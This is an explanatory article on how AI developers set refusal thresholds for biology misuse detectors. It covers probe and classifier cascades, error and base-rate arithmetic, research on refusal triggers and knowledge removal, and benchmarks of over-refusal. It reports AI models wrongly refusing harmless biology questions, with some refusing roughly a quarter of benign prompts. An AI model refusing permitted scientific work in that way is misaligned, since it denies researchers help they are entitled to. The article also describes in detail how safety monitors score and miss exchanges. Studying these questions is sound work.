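# Setting refusal thresholds for AI models when harmful and legitimate biology look alike

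## What a refusal threshold is and what it trades off

A refusal threshold is a number that an AI developer sets to determine which requests its model will refuse. An automated detector scores how hazardous each exchange between a user and the model is. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system withholds the answer or takes a milder step, such as passing the question to a weaker model. Developers use detectors against several kinds of misuse, and help with biological weapons is among the most serious. The threshold is also hard to set for biology, because dangerous questions are often identical to ordinary research questions.

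Suppose a virologist working on a vaccine and someone hoping to cause an outbreak both type the same sentence asking how to grow a particular virus. The system can see the text, and perhaps some earlier conversation, but not the purpose. Identical text gets an identical score, so either both people get an answer or neither does. The developer is therefore choosing a policy for everyone who might send that sentence. In its published constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. By its account, some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm. Others are fine even if most senders intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

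### Dual-use biology

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two medical examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril exists because scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A detector that blocked every question about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would block this kind of medical work along with weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of botulinum toxin, which several nations pursued as a weapon and doctors now use in tiny doses to treat migraine and muscle spasm.

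Asking users about their purpose does not solve this problem, because attackers can lie and some honest people do not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. More context does not always reveal the purpose either. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes research that worried Anthropic partly because a military institute was going to carry it out. Anthropic still did not know whether anyone intended to turn the work into a weapon.

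Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use areas, so a classifier on its own cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm. The company has a stake in this conclusion because it uses it to argue for its own programmes of vetted access. But the conclusion still holds when two people send identical text, since a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell them apart.

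### How an exchange gets a score

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, with enough detail to follow one exchange through it.

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, both when it reads a question and when it writes an answer. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, which together form the model's internal representation of the conversation so far. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. It multiplies each one by a weight fixed during training and adds the results to get a raw score, z. A standard function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a number between 0 and 1. This number looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 1% of the exchanges scored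 0.01 are hazardous.

The probe scores the answer while the model is still writing it, so one odd word could trigger a flag. To prevent this, the system keeps a running average of the scores, which crosses the threshold only after a consistent run of suspicious tokens. The training labels caused a second problem, because they apply to whole exchanges and a dangerous exchange can open with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would push the probe's score toward one half throughout such an opening. The researchers instead gave more weight to the tokens where the probe's harm scores were highest. This avoids pushing up the scores of harmless openings and heavily penalises confident false alarms. The heavy penalty makes sense because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

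When the probe's average crosses its threshold, the user notices nothing. The exchange goes on to an external classifier, a separate language model that judges the question and the answer together. (Here it is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which Anthropic fine-tuned for the job.) The system then combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In a hypothetical example, the probe gives 2 and the external classifier gives −1, so the combined score is 0.65, which σ turns into about 0.66. A final threshold of 0.5 would block the exchange and a threshold of 0.8 would allow it, even though the question, answer and detector are the same.

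This arrangement, in which a detector that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, is called a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues tested it for a month in a shadow deployment on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the cascade flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges.

Developers respond to flags differently. OpenAI blocks the response and starts an automated review, with human review if necessary, while Anthropic's system for Claude Fable 5 falls back to a less capable model, which answers instead.

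### Probes and external classifiers

The main advantage of a probe is that it takes little compute, because it reuses numbers the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller 4-billion-parameter Gemma as an external classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many, because an external classifier has to process the whole text again. However, an external classifier does not depend on the protected model's internals, and a developer can make one by giving an existing model instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes both prompted and specially fine-tuned classifiers.

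Anthropic trains its detectors on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a chemistry example in which help with college homework is acceptable but help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals is not.

The probe and the external classifiers were each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract dangerous information. The probe uses little compute but did surprisingly well, almost matching the Haiku classifier. However, it flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifier did. A detector's refusal rate on general conversation, which is mostly not about science, is therefore a poor guide to how often it will refuse biologists' legitimate requests.

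### Refusals the model has learned

Some refusals come from the model's own training rather than from a detector. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the two mechanisms separately. The company trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects such as virology or genetic engineering, it trains them to give high-level explanations and leave out the step-by-step detail that a novice would need. Separate monitors run continuously across the company's products and block responses that look unsafe, even if the model did not refuse.

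Over-refusal means refusing or blocking requests that should get an answer, whether the model or a detector does it. A biologist whose request is blocked may not be able to tell which was responsible, but the difference matters to the developer. The developer can adjust a detector's threshold directly, but a model learns to refuse during training, so making it slightly more permissive about virology means changing its training or its instructions and then checking what else has changed. Developers can also put the same model behind different safeguards for different people. Anthropic, for example, has a programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive access for biology.

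Detectors also change how cautious the model itself has to be. Anthropic accepts in its constitution that Claude will sometimes misjudge grey areas, and reasons that Claude need not act as the last line of defence when there are other safeguards.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an exchange that the detector flags although it should have gone through. A false negative is an exchange that the detector lets through although it should have raised a flag. Each has a rate, and the two rates have different denominators:

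- false positive rate = legitimate exchanges flagged ÷ all legitimate exchanges
- false negative rate = hazardous exchanges missed ÷ all hazardous exchanges

A published false positive rate means little to someone who has not seen the rules behind it, because those rules determine which flags count as errors. Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive when the content falls outside the scope of its rules. In August 2026 the rules for Fable 5 still covered professional virology, toxicology and molecular design. If an honest virologist's question was sent to the weaker model, Anthropic therefore counted the flag as correct, though the virologist would presumably have called it a false positive. Anthropic does count flags as false positives when they fall in what it calls a safety margin, meaning content it judges very probably benign but blocks as a precaution.

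Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also flags more legitimate work. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of hazards caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A detector that scored at random would produce a straight diagonal line, while a perfect detector would reach the corner where every hazard is caught and nothing legitimate is flagged.

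Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both takes a better detector. Learned refusals can improve in a similar way. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refused fewer harmless ones. That result covers harmful requests in general, and biology may be harder. Better training cannot separate two identical texts, so the more often attackers and scientists send the same words, the more errors even the best possible detector must make.

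### A million questions

The number of scientists a detector blocks for each attacker it stops depends on both its error rates and the base rate, the share of exchanges that are truly hazardous. In a hypothetical example, users send a million biology questions, ten of which are hazardous, so the base rate is one in 100,000. The detector catches 95% of the hazardous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

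It catches nine or ten of the ten hazardous questions. It also flags 1% of 999,990 legitimate ones, or about 10,000. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and here it is about 0.095%, or one flag in 1,050. In general, if s is the share of hazards caught, f the false positive rate and b the base rate,

precision = s·b ÷ (s·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the detector would have to catch 95% of the hazards while flagging only one in about 105,000 legitimate questions.

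Two more settings of the same imaginary detector show how the exchange rate between the errors shifts along the curve:

| Threshold | Hazards caught | False positive rate | Legitimate questions flagged | Hazards missed (of 10, on average) | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 144 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 50,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 5,050 |

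Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks about 3,600 more legitimate questions for each additional hazard caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, blocks about 100,000 more for each. An average over all flags hides this increase. A developer considering a stricter threshold needs to know how many more legitimate questions it would block per additional hazard caught, which can be far higher than the average so far.

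The middle threshold may still be right. If one missed hazard could contribute to an epidemic, blocking 10,000 questions might be justified, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. But a flag is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. Hazards are about 95 times more common in flagged traffic than in traffic as a whole, yet more than 99.9% of flagged traffic is innocent. Anyone who suspended accounts based on a flag alone would almost always be suspending scientists and students.

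The base rate matters as much as the quality of the detector. If 1,000 of the million questions were hazardous instead of ten, the same detector at the middle threshold would have a precision of nearly 9%. Ten in a million is an illustrative guess, and a developer cannot read the true number directly from its logs because the people it most needs to count have reason to make their questions look ordinary.

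Because hazardous questions are rare, developers can also use the flag rate to approximate the false positive rate. In the example, the detector flags 1.001% of all questions and 1% of legitimate ones. The approximation holds only for the traffic on which the flag rate was measured. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% across all Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in their test. If biology made up 2% of that traffic (another invented figure) and every flag fell on biology, the detector would be flagging 2.5% of biology questions, fifty times the overall rate.

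A cascade improves these odds by raising the base rate of hazards among the questions that reach the second detector. In the example, the detector at its middle threshold passes on about 10,010 questions, of which nine or ten are hazardous, so the base rate rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,050. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false positives from 10,000 to about 100 and still catch nine of the ten hazards. About one flag in twelve would then be correct. But this assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, and two detectors that both react to the vocabulary of virology will tend to flag the same legitimate questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, their probe's scores agreed less closely with their external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which is a reason to pair a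 probe with an external classifier. They measured that agreement on attacks, though, and the reduction in false positives depends on how closely the scores agree on legitimate science.

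## How closely hazardous and ordinary biology sit inside a model

A detector can confuse legitimate and hazardous biology questions for three reasons. The questions may share a topic, as when one person asks how vaccine makers weaken a virus and another asks about strengthening one. They may share wording, as when a harmless request contains phrases that appeared mostly in the detector's hazardous training examples. Or they may be the same request, sent by people with different intentions.

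Better representations can help when harmful and legitimate requests share a topic or similar wording. Because the texts still differ, the model computes different activations for them, and a better-trained detector may learn to separate the harmful requests from the legitimate ones. If two senders submit identical requests, telling them apart requires information from outside the text, such as a verified identity.

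How often requests are identical depends on how much of the conversation the detector reads. Two people may send the same sentence after very different conversations, so a detector that reads the whole conversation has more information than one that reads only the last message.

### How far apart the scores have to be

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of radar work, shows how overlap limits every possible threshold. Suppose that a detector's scores for legitimate requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for hazardous requests follow a curve of the same shape with a higher mean, d. If the threshold is t, then

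false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

share of hazards caught = Φ(d − t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires t to be about 3.09, whatever the value of d. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the detector then catches Φ(2 − 3.09) = Φ(−1.09), or about 14% of hazards. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Hazards caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | At 1% | At 5% |
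|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 46% | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 82% | 95% | 99% |

A developer can move along a row by changing the threshold, but moving down a column requires a better detector or a model whose representations keep the two kinds of request further apart.

If a detector's average scores for hazardous and legitimate requests are two standard deviations apart, it would score a randomly chosen hazardous request above a randomly chosen legitimate one 92% of the time. Yet at a 0.1% false positive rate, it would miss six out of seven hazardous requests. For even half of its flags to be correct, the detector in the million-question example had to catch 95% of hazards while flagging only about one in 105,000 legitimate questions. On these assumptions, that requires a distance of about 5.9 standard deviations.

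The same arithmetic shows how much more often a detector flags biologists' legitimate questions because they share a topic with hazardous ones. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags 0.1% of ordinary conversation. If legitimate biology questions score one standard deviation higher on average, the detector flags 1.8% of them, and if they score two higher, it flags 14%.

Identical requests limit how many hazards the detector can catch. Suppose a quarter of the hazardous requests are word-for-word copies of typical legitimate ones. The detector flags the copies as rarely as it flags the originals, so at a distance of four standard deviations its catch rate falls from 82% to about 61%. Even if it caught every other hazard, its catch rate would be only about 75%.

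Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on the far tail of the legitimate scores, where a developer has the fewest examples. So these figures illustrate how quickly detection gets worse as overlap grows, but they don't predict how any particular detector will perform.

### Refusals that follow the wording

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the wording problem in refusals that a model learns, rather than in a separate detector, in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Developers often teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmful queries paired with refusals. But most of the words in a harmful query are harmless. One of the study's examples asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. Asking for help and making a video are both innocent, but training links them to refusal along with the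 fraud.

The researchers call these innocent parts refusal triggers. They extracted them by having OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training query and keep everything else, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. A query about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. At Level 1, it kept every entity, event and action and changed only the phrasing. At Level 2, it could drop one of them. At Level 3, it could drop any number, which turned the filing cabinet query into a general question about safely getting documents from an office.

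Every version was benign, so ideally the models would have refused none of them. The table gives refusal rates for two small open models before and after the refusal training:

| Version of the query | Llama 3 variant, before | Llama 3 variant, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 94.7% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 94.4% |
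| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 92.0% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 61.9% |

Llama 2 was trained only on harmful examples, while the Llama 3 variant, whose makers had already removed most of its refusals, was trained on both harmful and harmless ones. When the Llama 3 variant was trained on harmful examples alone, it refused between 96% and 100% of the queries at every level.

Paraphrasing alone made almost no difference to refusals. The large fall came at Level 3, where the rewording removed some of the content, so these refusals seem to depend more on the things and actions in a query than on its exact words. This is a problem for biologists, who have to name the organism and the technique to get a useful answer. Part of the fall, though, happened because Level 3 queries are vaguer and give a model less to refuse. Llama 2's refusals fell from 22% to 3% across the same rewordings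 even before the extra training.

The study also offers evidence that better training data can reduce this kind of error. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3 variant again, replacing about 22,000 generic harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers. Its refusal rate fell from 99% to 5% on harmless database questions, which routinely use words that sound alarming elsewhere, such as "drop", "inject" and "execute". But the share of harmful requests it answered on one test rose from 1.4% to 8%. When the researchers built the harmless examples from the Level 2 or Level 3 rewordings instead, the model answered fewer harmful requests but refused far more ordinary ones.

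All of these models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and they didn't test biology. Database questions may also be an easy case, because "drop" means something different in a database command than in a threat, while "virulence" means the same thing to a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

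Xue and colleagues also looked at the model's activations, which they call hidden states. They measured how similar two queries were with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The researchers compared the triggers with each query in Koala, a set of general chatbot requests. They took the activations at the final token, calculated the cosine similarity in each layer from the fifteenth upwards, and averaged the results. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers most similar to each query. Queries that the fine-tuned Llama 2 refused were closer to their nearest triggers than queries it answered.

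Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that closeness to a trigger leads to a wrong refusal. But it matters which token is treated as the final one, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the instruction.

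At each point, the researchers located one cluster of activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the instruction, but had moved closer to the harmful cluster by the end of the whole prompt. Harmful requests that the model answered showed the opposite pattern. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

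This weakens the similarity result. The fine-tuned Llama 2 refused about 95% of the triggers. If the final token in that study was the last token of the whole prompt, any two refused queries might look alike there, regardless of topic. So the similarity could be a result of the refusals as well as a cause of them. Repeating the measurement at the end of the instruction would help settle this.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals have different effects. They calculated a direction for harmfulness by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one, then added it to the activations for harmless instructions, a technique called steering. They attached a question to each instruction asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model could answer only "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly".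 Steering along a separate refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although it made the model refuse the harmless instructions when the question was not attached.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the refusal direction had not produced a refusal, because "No" is an answer. The researchers replied that the direction may trigger the wording of a refusal more than a decision to decline. If so, "refusal" is an imprecise name for it, but this doesn't affect the finding that the two signals appear at different points in the prompt.

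The finding suggests that developers could fix some over-refusal. If a model has already represented a request as harmless, a detector that reads its activations at the right point could prevent a mistaken refusal. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector and report that it was particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused. It may help less in dual-use biology, because the experiments used instructions that people could label harmful or harmless in advance, and a virology protocol may fit neither label. In a LessWrong post about the same work, Zhao and colleagues add that the direction in the activations that represents harmfulness can vary between categories of risk, while the direction for refusal is more consistent. Evidence that a detector can tell fraud from ordinary business is therefore only weak evidence that it can tell harmful virology from legitimate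 virology.

### Benign science and the linear probe

The clearest sign that a shared topic causes trouble in a commercial system comes from Cunningham and colleagues. Their probe flagged more benign science than the external classifiers did, even though all of them refused the same share of general conversation. The researchers don't report the size of the difference or break it down by field, so nobody outside the company can tell whether biologists would notice it.

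They don't explain the difference either. One plausible cause is that the probe only adds up weighted activations. If technical biology was common among the hazardous training examples, activations that track the topic would get positive weights and raise the score of every biology question. An external classifier is a full language model, so it can treat the same term differently depending on the rest of the exchange.

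The problem could also come from the probe's training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that adding more didn't improve its performance. More data of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help, but adding harmless science chosen to resemble the hazardous examples might.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

The closest thing to a published measurement of the overlap between hazardous and ordinary biology comes from research on deleting hazardous knowledge from models. If a model stored hazardous virology separately from everything else, researchers could remove it without harming the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

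An early attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model came close to leaving the rest intact. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, along with a method for making a model fail it. The method, an early version of what researchers now call RMU, trains the model so that its activations for hazardous text move away from their original values while its activations for Wikipedia text stay in place. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model lost much of its introductory virology, though it kept its college biology.

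The researchers had also collected ordinary biology papers, which they could have used as the protected text instead of Wikipedia. They found that the method worked better when the protected text was unlike the hazardous text, because the model tended to relearn what it had lost when the two were similar. This is a second sign of overlap. It also means that the virology result came from a method that did nothing to protect virology.

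Removing knowledge of other fields can also damage closely related subjects. When the same researchers removed knowledge of law, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics barely affected mathematics, but the model was already so poor at mathematics that it had little accuracy to lose. However, *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports only slight losses on closely related safe subjects, both for RMU and for its own method.

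More recent work tries to control, during training, where a model stores knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English Wikipedia so that articles labelled as biology changed only a small reserved part of each layer, then set that part to zero. For comparison, they trained other models with some of the articles left out. Leaving out only the biology articles made a model worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment. Zeroing the reserved part removed more biology and did more damage to those neighbouring subjects, though less than leaving out their articles as well. But the researchers removed all of biology, not just the hazardous part, and their model had only 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful test of dangerous capabilities.

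Shilov and colleagues also cite a filter that other researchers built to remove hazardous biology from training data. It caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it removed was hazardous. The second figure is low partly because hazardous text is rare, as in the million-question example, so it doesn't reflect only the overlap between hazardous and ordinary biology.

There is some evidence that separation improves as models grow, though not yet for virology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language a removable module each, in models of between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They measured the effect of removing a module as the fraction of the full model's training compute needed to predict text from the missing field as well as the model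 without that module did. In models that kept virology and lost the other three fields, that fraction fell as the models grew, while performance on general text held up. The authors suspect that small models predict specialist text mostly through their general command of language, and that only larger models learn much specialist knowledge that can be removed.

Because those models kept their virology, the trend doesn't show how cleanly virology could be removed from a larger model. It doesn't show whether a field separates from closely related fields either, since the general text consisted of web pages, computer code and scientific papers from many fields. The virology module also held both safe and hazardous virology. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

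Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured the damage to neighbouring subjects in larger, more recent models. These were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. The researchers added new experts, trained the model to concentrate hazardous biology in them, deleted them, and finished with a light round of RMU. Accuracy changed as follows:

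| Model | Hazardous biology questions | Ten biology and health subjects | All other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% → 29.6% | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% → 33.6% | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% |

The biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam but account for between 57% and 75% of the total loss. The researchers pool the ten subjects, so the figures don't show whether scores fell as much in genetics as in virology. When they removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead, computer science subjects lost between 15 and 23 points, about as large a loss as in biology and health.

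The 20-point loss depends partly on the method, so it does not measure the size of the overlap. In a control experiment on Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues left out the new experts and applied only the RMU step. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell almost as far, to 33.3%, but accuracy on the biology and health subjects fell only about three points, to 85.8%.

The researchers then trained both versions further on general instructions that contained no life science. The RMU-only version recovered to 81.0% on the hazardous questions, while the version without the extra experts reached 64.6%. RMU alone had apparently suppressed the knowledge without removing much of it, which may be why it spared the neighbouring subjects. Deleting experts may instead have harmed those subjects because it removes more than it needs to. On Gemma 4, a separately tuned version of RMU hurt the biology and health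 subjects as much as deletion did, so the damage depends on the model and the settings as well as on any overlap.

Even a precise measurement of this damage would be of little use for judging detectors. Removal changes the parameters that a model uses to answer questions, and the same parameters can serve many subjects. A detector only needs the activations for hazardous and legitimate exchanges to differ in some consistent way. They can differ even when the model handles both with the same parameters. How well a threshold can separate the two depends on the distance between their detector scores, relative to the spread of those scores, on the questions that scientists and attackers actually send. No developer appears to have published that distance for a frontier model, or the distances between its representations of subfields such as vaccine virology, immunology and toxicology.

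## Measuring wrong refusals and missed hazards in biology

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely see a detector's scores, but they can write a set of test questions, send them to many models and count the refusals. To turn those counts into error rates, they have to label each question as one a model should answer or one it should refuse. Biologists can disagree about these labels, and changing a label can turn a correct refusal into an error.

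Two benchmarks differ in how they label similar requests to design a binder, a molecule that sticks to a particular target. A binder for a toxin may become an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) labels a request for binders to a snake toxin as routine research because it resembles published work on antivenom. *RefusalBench*, which its developers ran in May 2026, includes a similar request involving a bacterial toxin, but labels it dual-use and counts a refusal as correct. A model that refused both requests, or answered both, would be scored right on one and wrong on the other.

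XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, included both harmless requests that sound dangerous and requests that are dangerous. OR-Bench later compared 32 models and found that those that blocked more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, according to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026).

### Labels from experts and labels from rules

BioTIER's labels rest on expert judgement. Marshall and colleagues work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

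- Catastrophe avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow range of the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for almost everyone.
- Biomedical dual-use (149 prompts) covers research that someone could misuse. A model should refuse these prompts for the general public but answer them for verified researchers.
- Related biology (144 prompts) covers harmless questions that a model should always answer.

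The related-biology tier has 24 themes with six prompts each. The researchers call ten of the themes close to the boundary. These cover sensitive subjects, such as virology or the history of biological weapons, but only at a general or well-known level. One prompt in this group is a question about how to distinguish antibodies from a vaccine from those from an infection. The other 14 themes are ordinary subjects such as biochemistry and stem cells.

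The same model can have very different error rates depending on who is assumed to be using it. When the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 22 April 2026, it refused 33 of the 144 related-biology prompts in at least seven runs out of ten, a wrong refusal rate of 23%. By the same measure, it refused 146 of the 149 dual-use prompts. BioTIER counts those refusals as correct because it scores models as the general public would use them. If the user were a verified researcher, those refusals would also be errors, and the wrong refusal rate would be 179 out of 293, or 61%.

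*RefusalBench* classifies prompts by a rule instead of case-by-case judgement. Its 141 prompts, all about protein design, form 47 triples. Within a triple, the task stays the same and only the target changes. The benign version involves a human protein that no biosecurity regulation covers. The dual-use version involves an organism or toxin that the United States regulates as a select agent, that the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls) lists, or that requires a high-containment laboratory. A borderline version falls in between.

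Anyone who applies the rule should get the same labels, and because the task doesn't change within a triple, a difference in refusals is probably due to the target. BioTIER lacks this control. Its harmless prompts are on average shorter, less detailed and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so a model could score fairly well by refusing anything long and practical. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the organism and not on what the scientist wants to do with it, so a request for a treatment can fall in the same tier as a request to make a toxin more stable.

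### Refusals across 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between 6 April and 24 June 2026, sending each prompt ten times, and published the results in July. They counted a response as a refusal if the provider's system reported a block. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the response provided the content the user had requested. A partial answer or an answer with warnings counted as an answer, while general information in place of the requested content counted as a refusal.

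The table gives scores for seven of the models. "Correct refusals" covers the 398 prompts in the catastrophe-avoidance and dual-use tiers.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Correct refusals | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 April | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 May | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | about 98% or more |
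| GPT-oss 120B | 9 June | 47.1% | about 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | about 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 May | 5.6% | about 98% or more |

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score of all 52 models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest. GPT-oss 120B had the highest score among open-weight models. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and nearly all of the serious over-refusal came from Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models.

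There is a loose tradeoff between refusing hazardous prompts and answering harmless ones. The models that refused the largest share of hazardous prompts also refused the largest share of harmless ones. Yet among models that answered nearly every harmless prompt, correct refusals ranged from 5.6% to more than 70%, which suggests that a developer with weak safeguards can tighten them considerably before blocking much harmless biology. The changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July roughly fit this pattern. Its correct refusals rose by 28 points, while its score on harmless prompts moved by no more than about two. Scores can also change in the other direction or for harmless prompts alone. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% in early November.

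In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the organisation attributes wrong refusals mainly to misjudgements at the edge of risk, rather than blanket refusal of biology. The counts mostly support this. Of the 33 harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 refused, 23 came from the boundary themes:

| Model | Boundary prompts refused (of 60) | Ordinary biology prompts refused (of 84) |
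|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22 April 2026) | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (11 May 2026) | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

A model that refuses one in eight or one in twelve ordinary biology questions is refusing questions that aren't near the boundary between harmful and legitimate work. Sonnet 4.6 refused three of the six prompts on protein engineering, a theme the researchers had classed as plainly benign. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

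The overall score also depends on the mix of prompts. Boundary prompts make up 42% of BioTIER's harmless set because the researchers wanted to test the boundary closely. If boundary prompts made up 5% of the biology questions people actually ask (an invented figure), Sonnet 4.6's wrong refusal rate would fall from 23% to about 13%.

### Youden's J

Developers have begun to report BioTIER scores for their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives Beam a score of 64.6% on the prompts it should refuse, the second highest of 13 models. It also notes that a high refusal rate doesn't capture what is lost when a model refuses legitimate requests.

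*RefusalBench* shows why ranking models by refusal rate is a poor way to compare their safety. It tested 19 models in May 2026, with five runs per prompt and a panel of AI judges to classify the responses. Refusal rates over all 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts and 91.5% of the benign ones, so a refusal from it is almost no evidence that a request is hazardous.

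Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, takes both kinds of error into account:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

Youden's J is the share of hazardous requests a model refuses (the true positive rate) minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses (the false positive rate). J is 1 for a model that refuses every hazardous request and no legitimate ones. It is 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate, however high that rate is, and negative for a model that refuses legitimate requests more often than hazardous ones.

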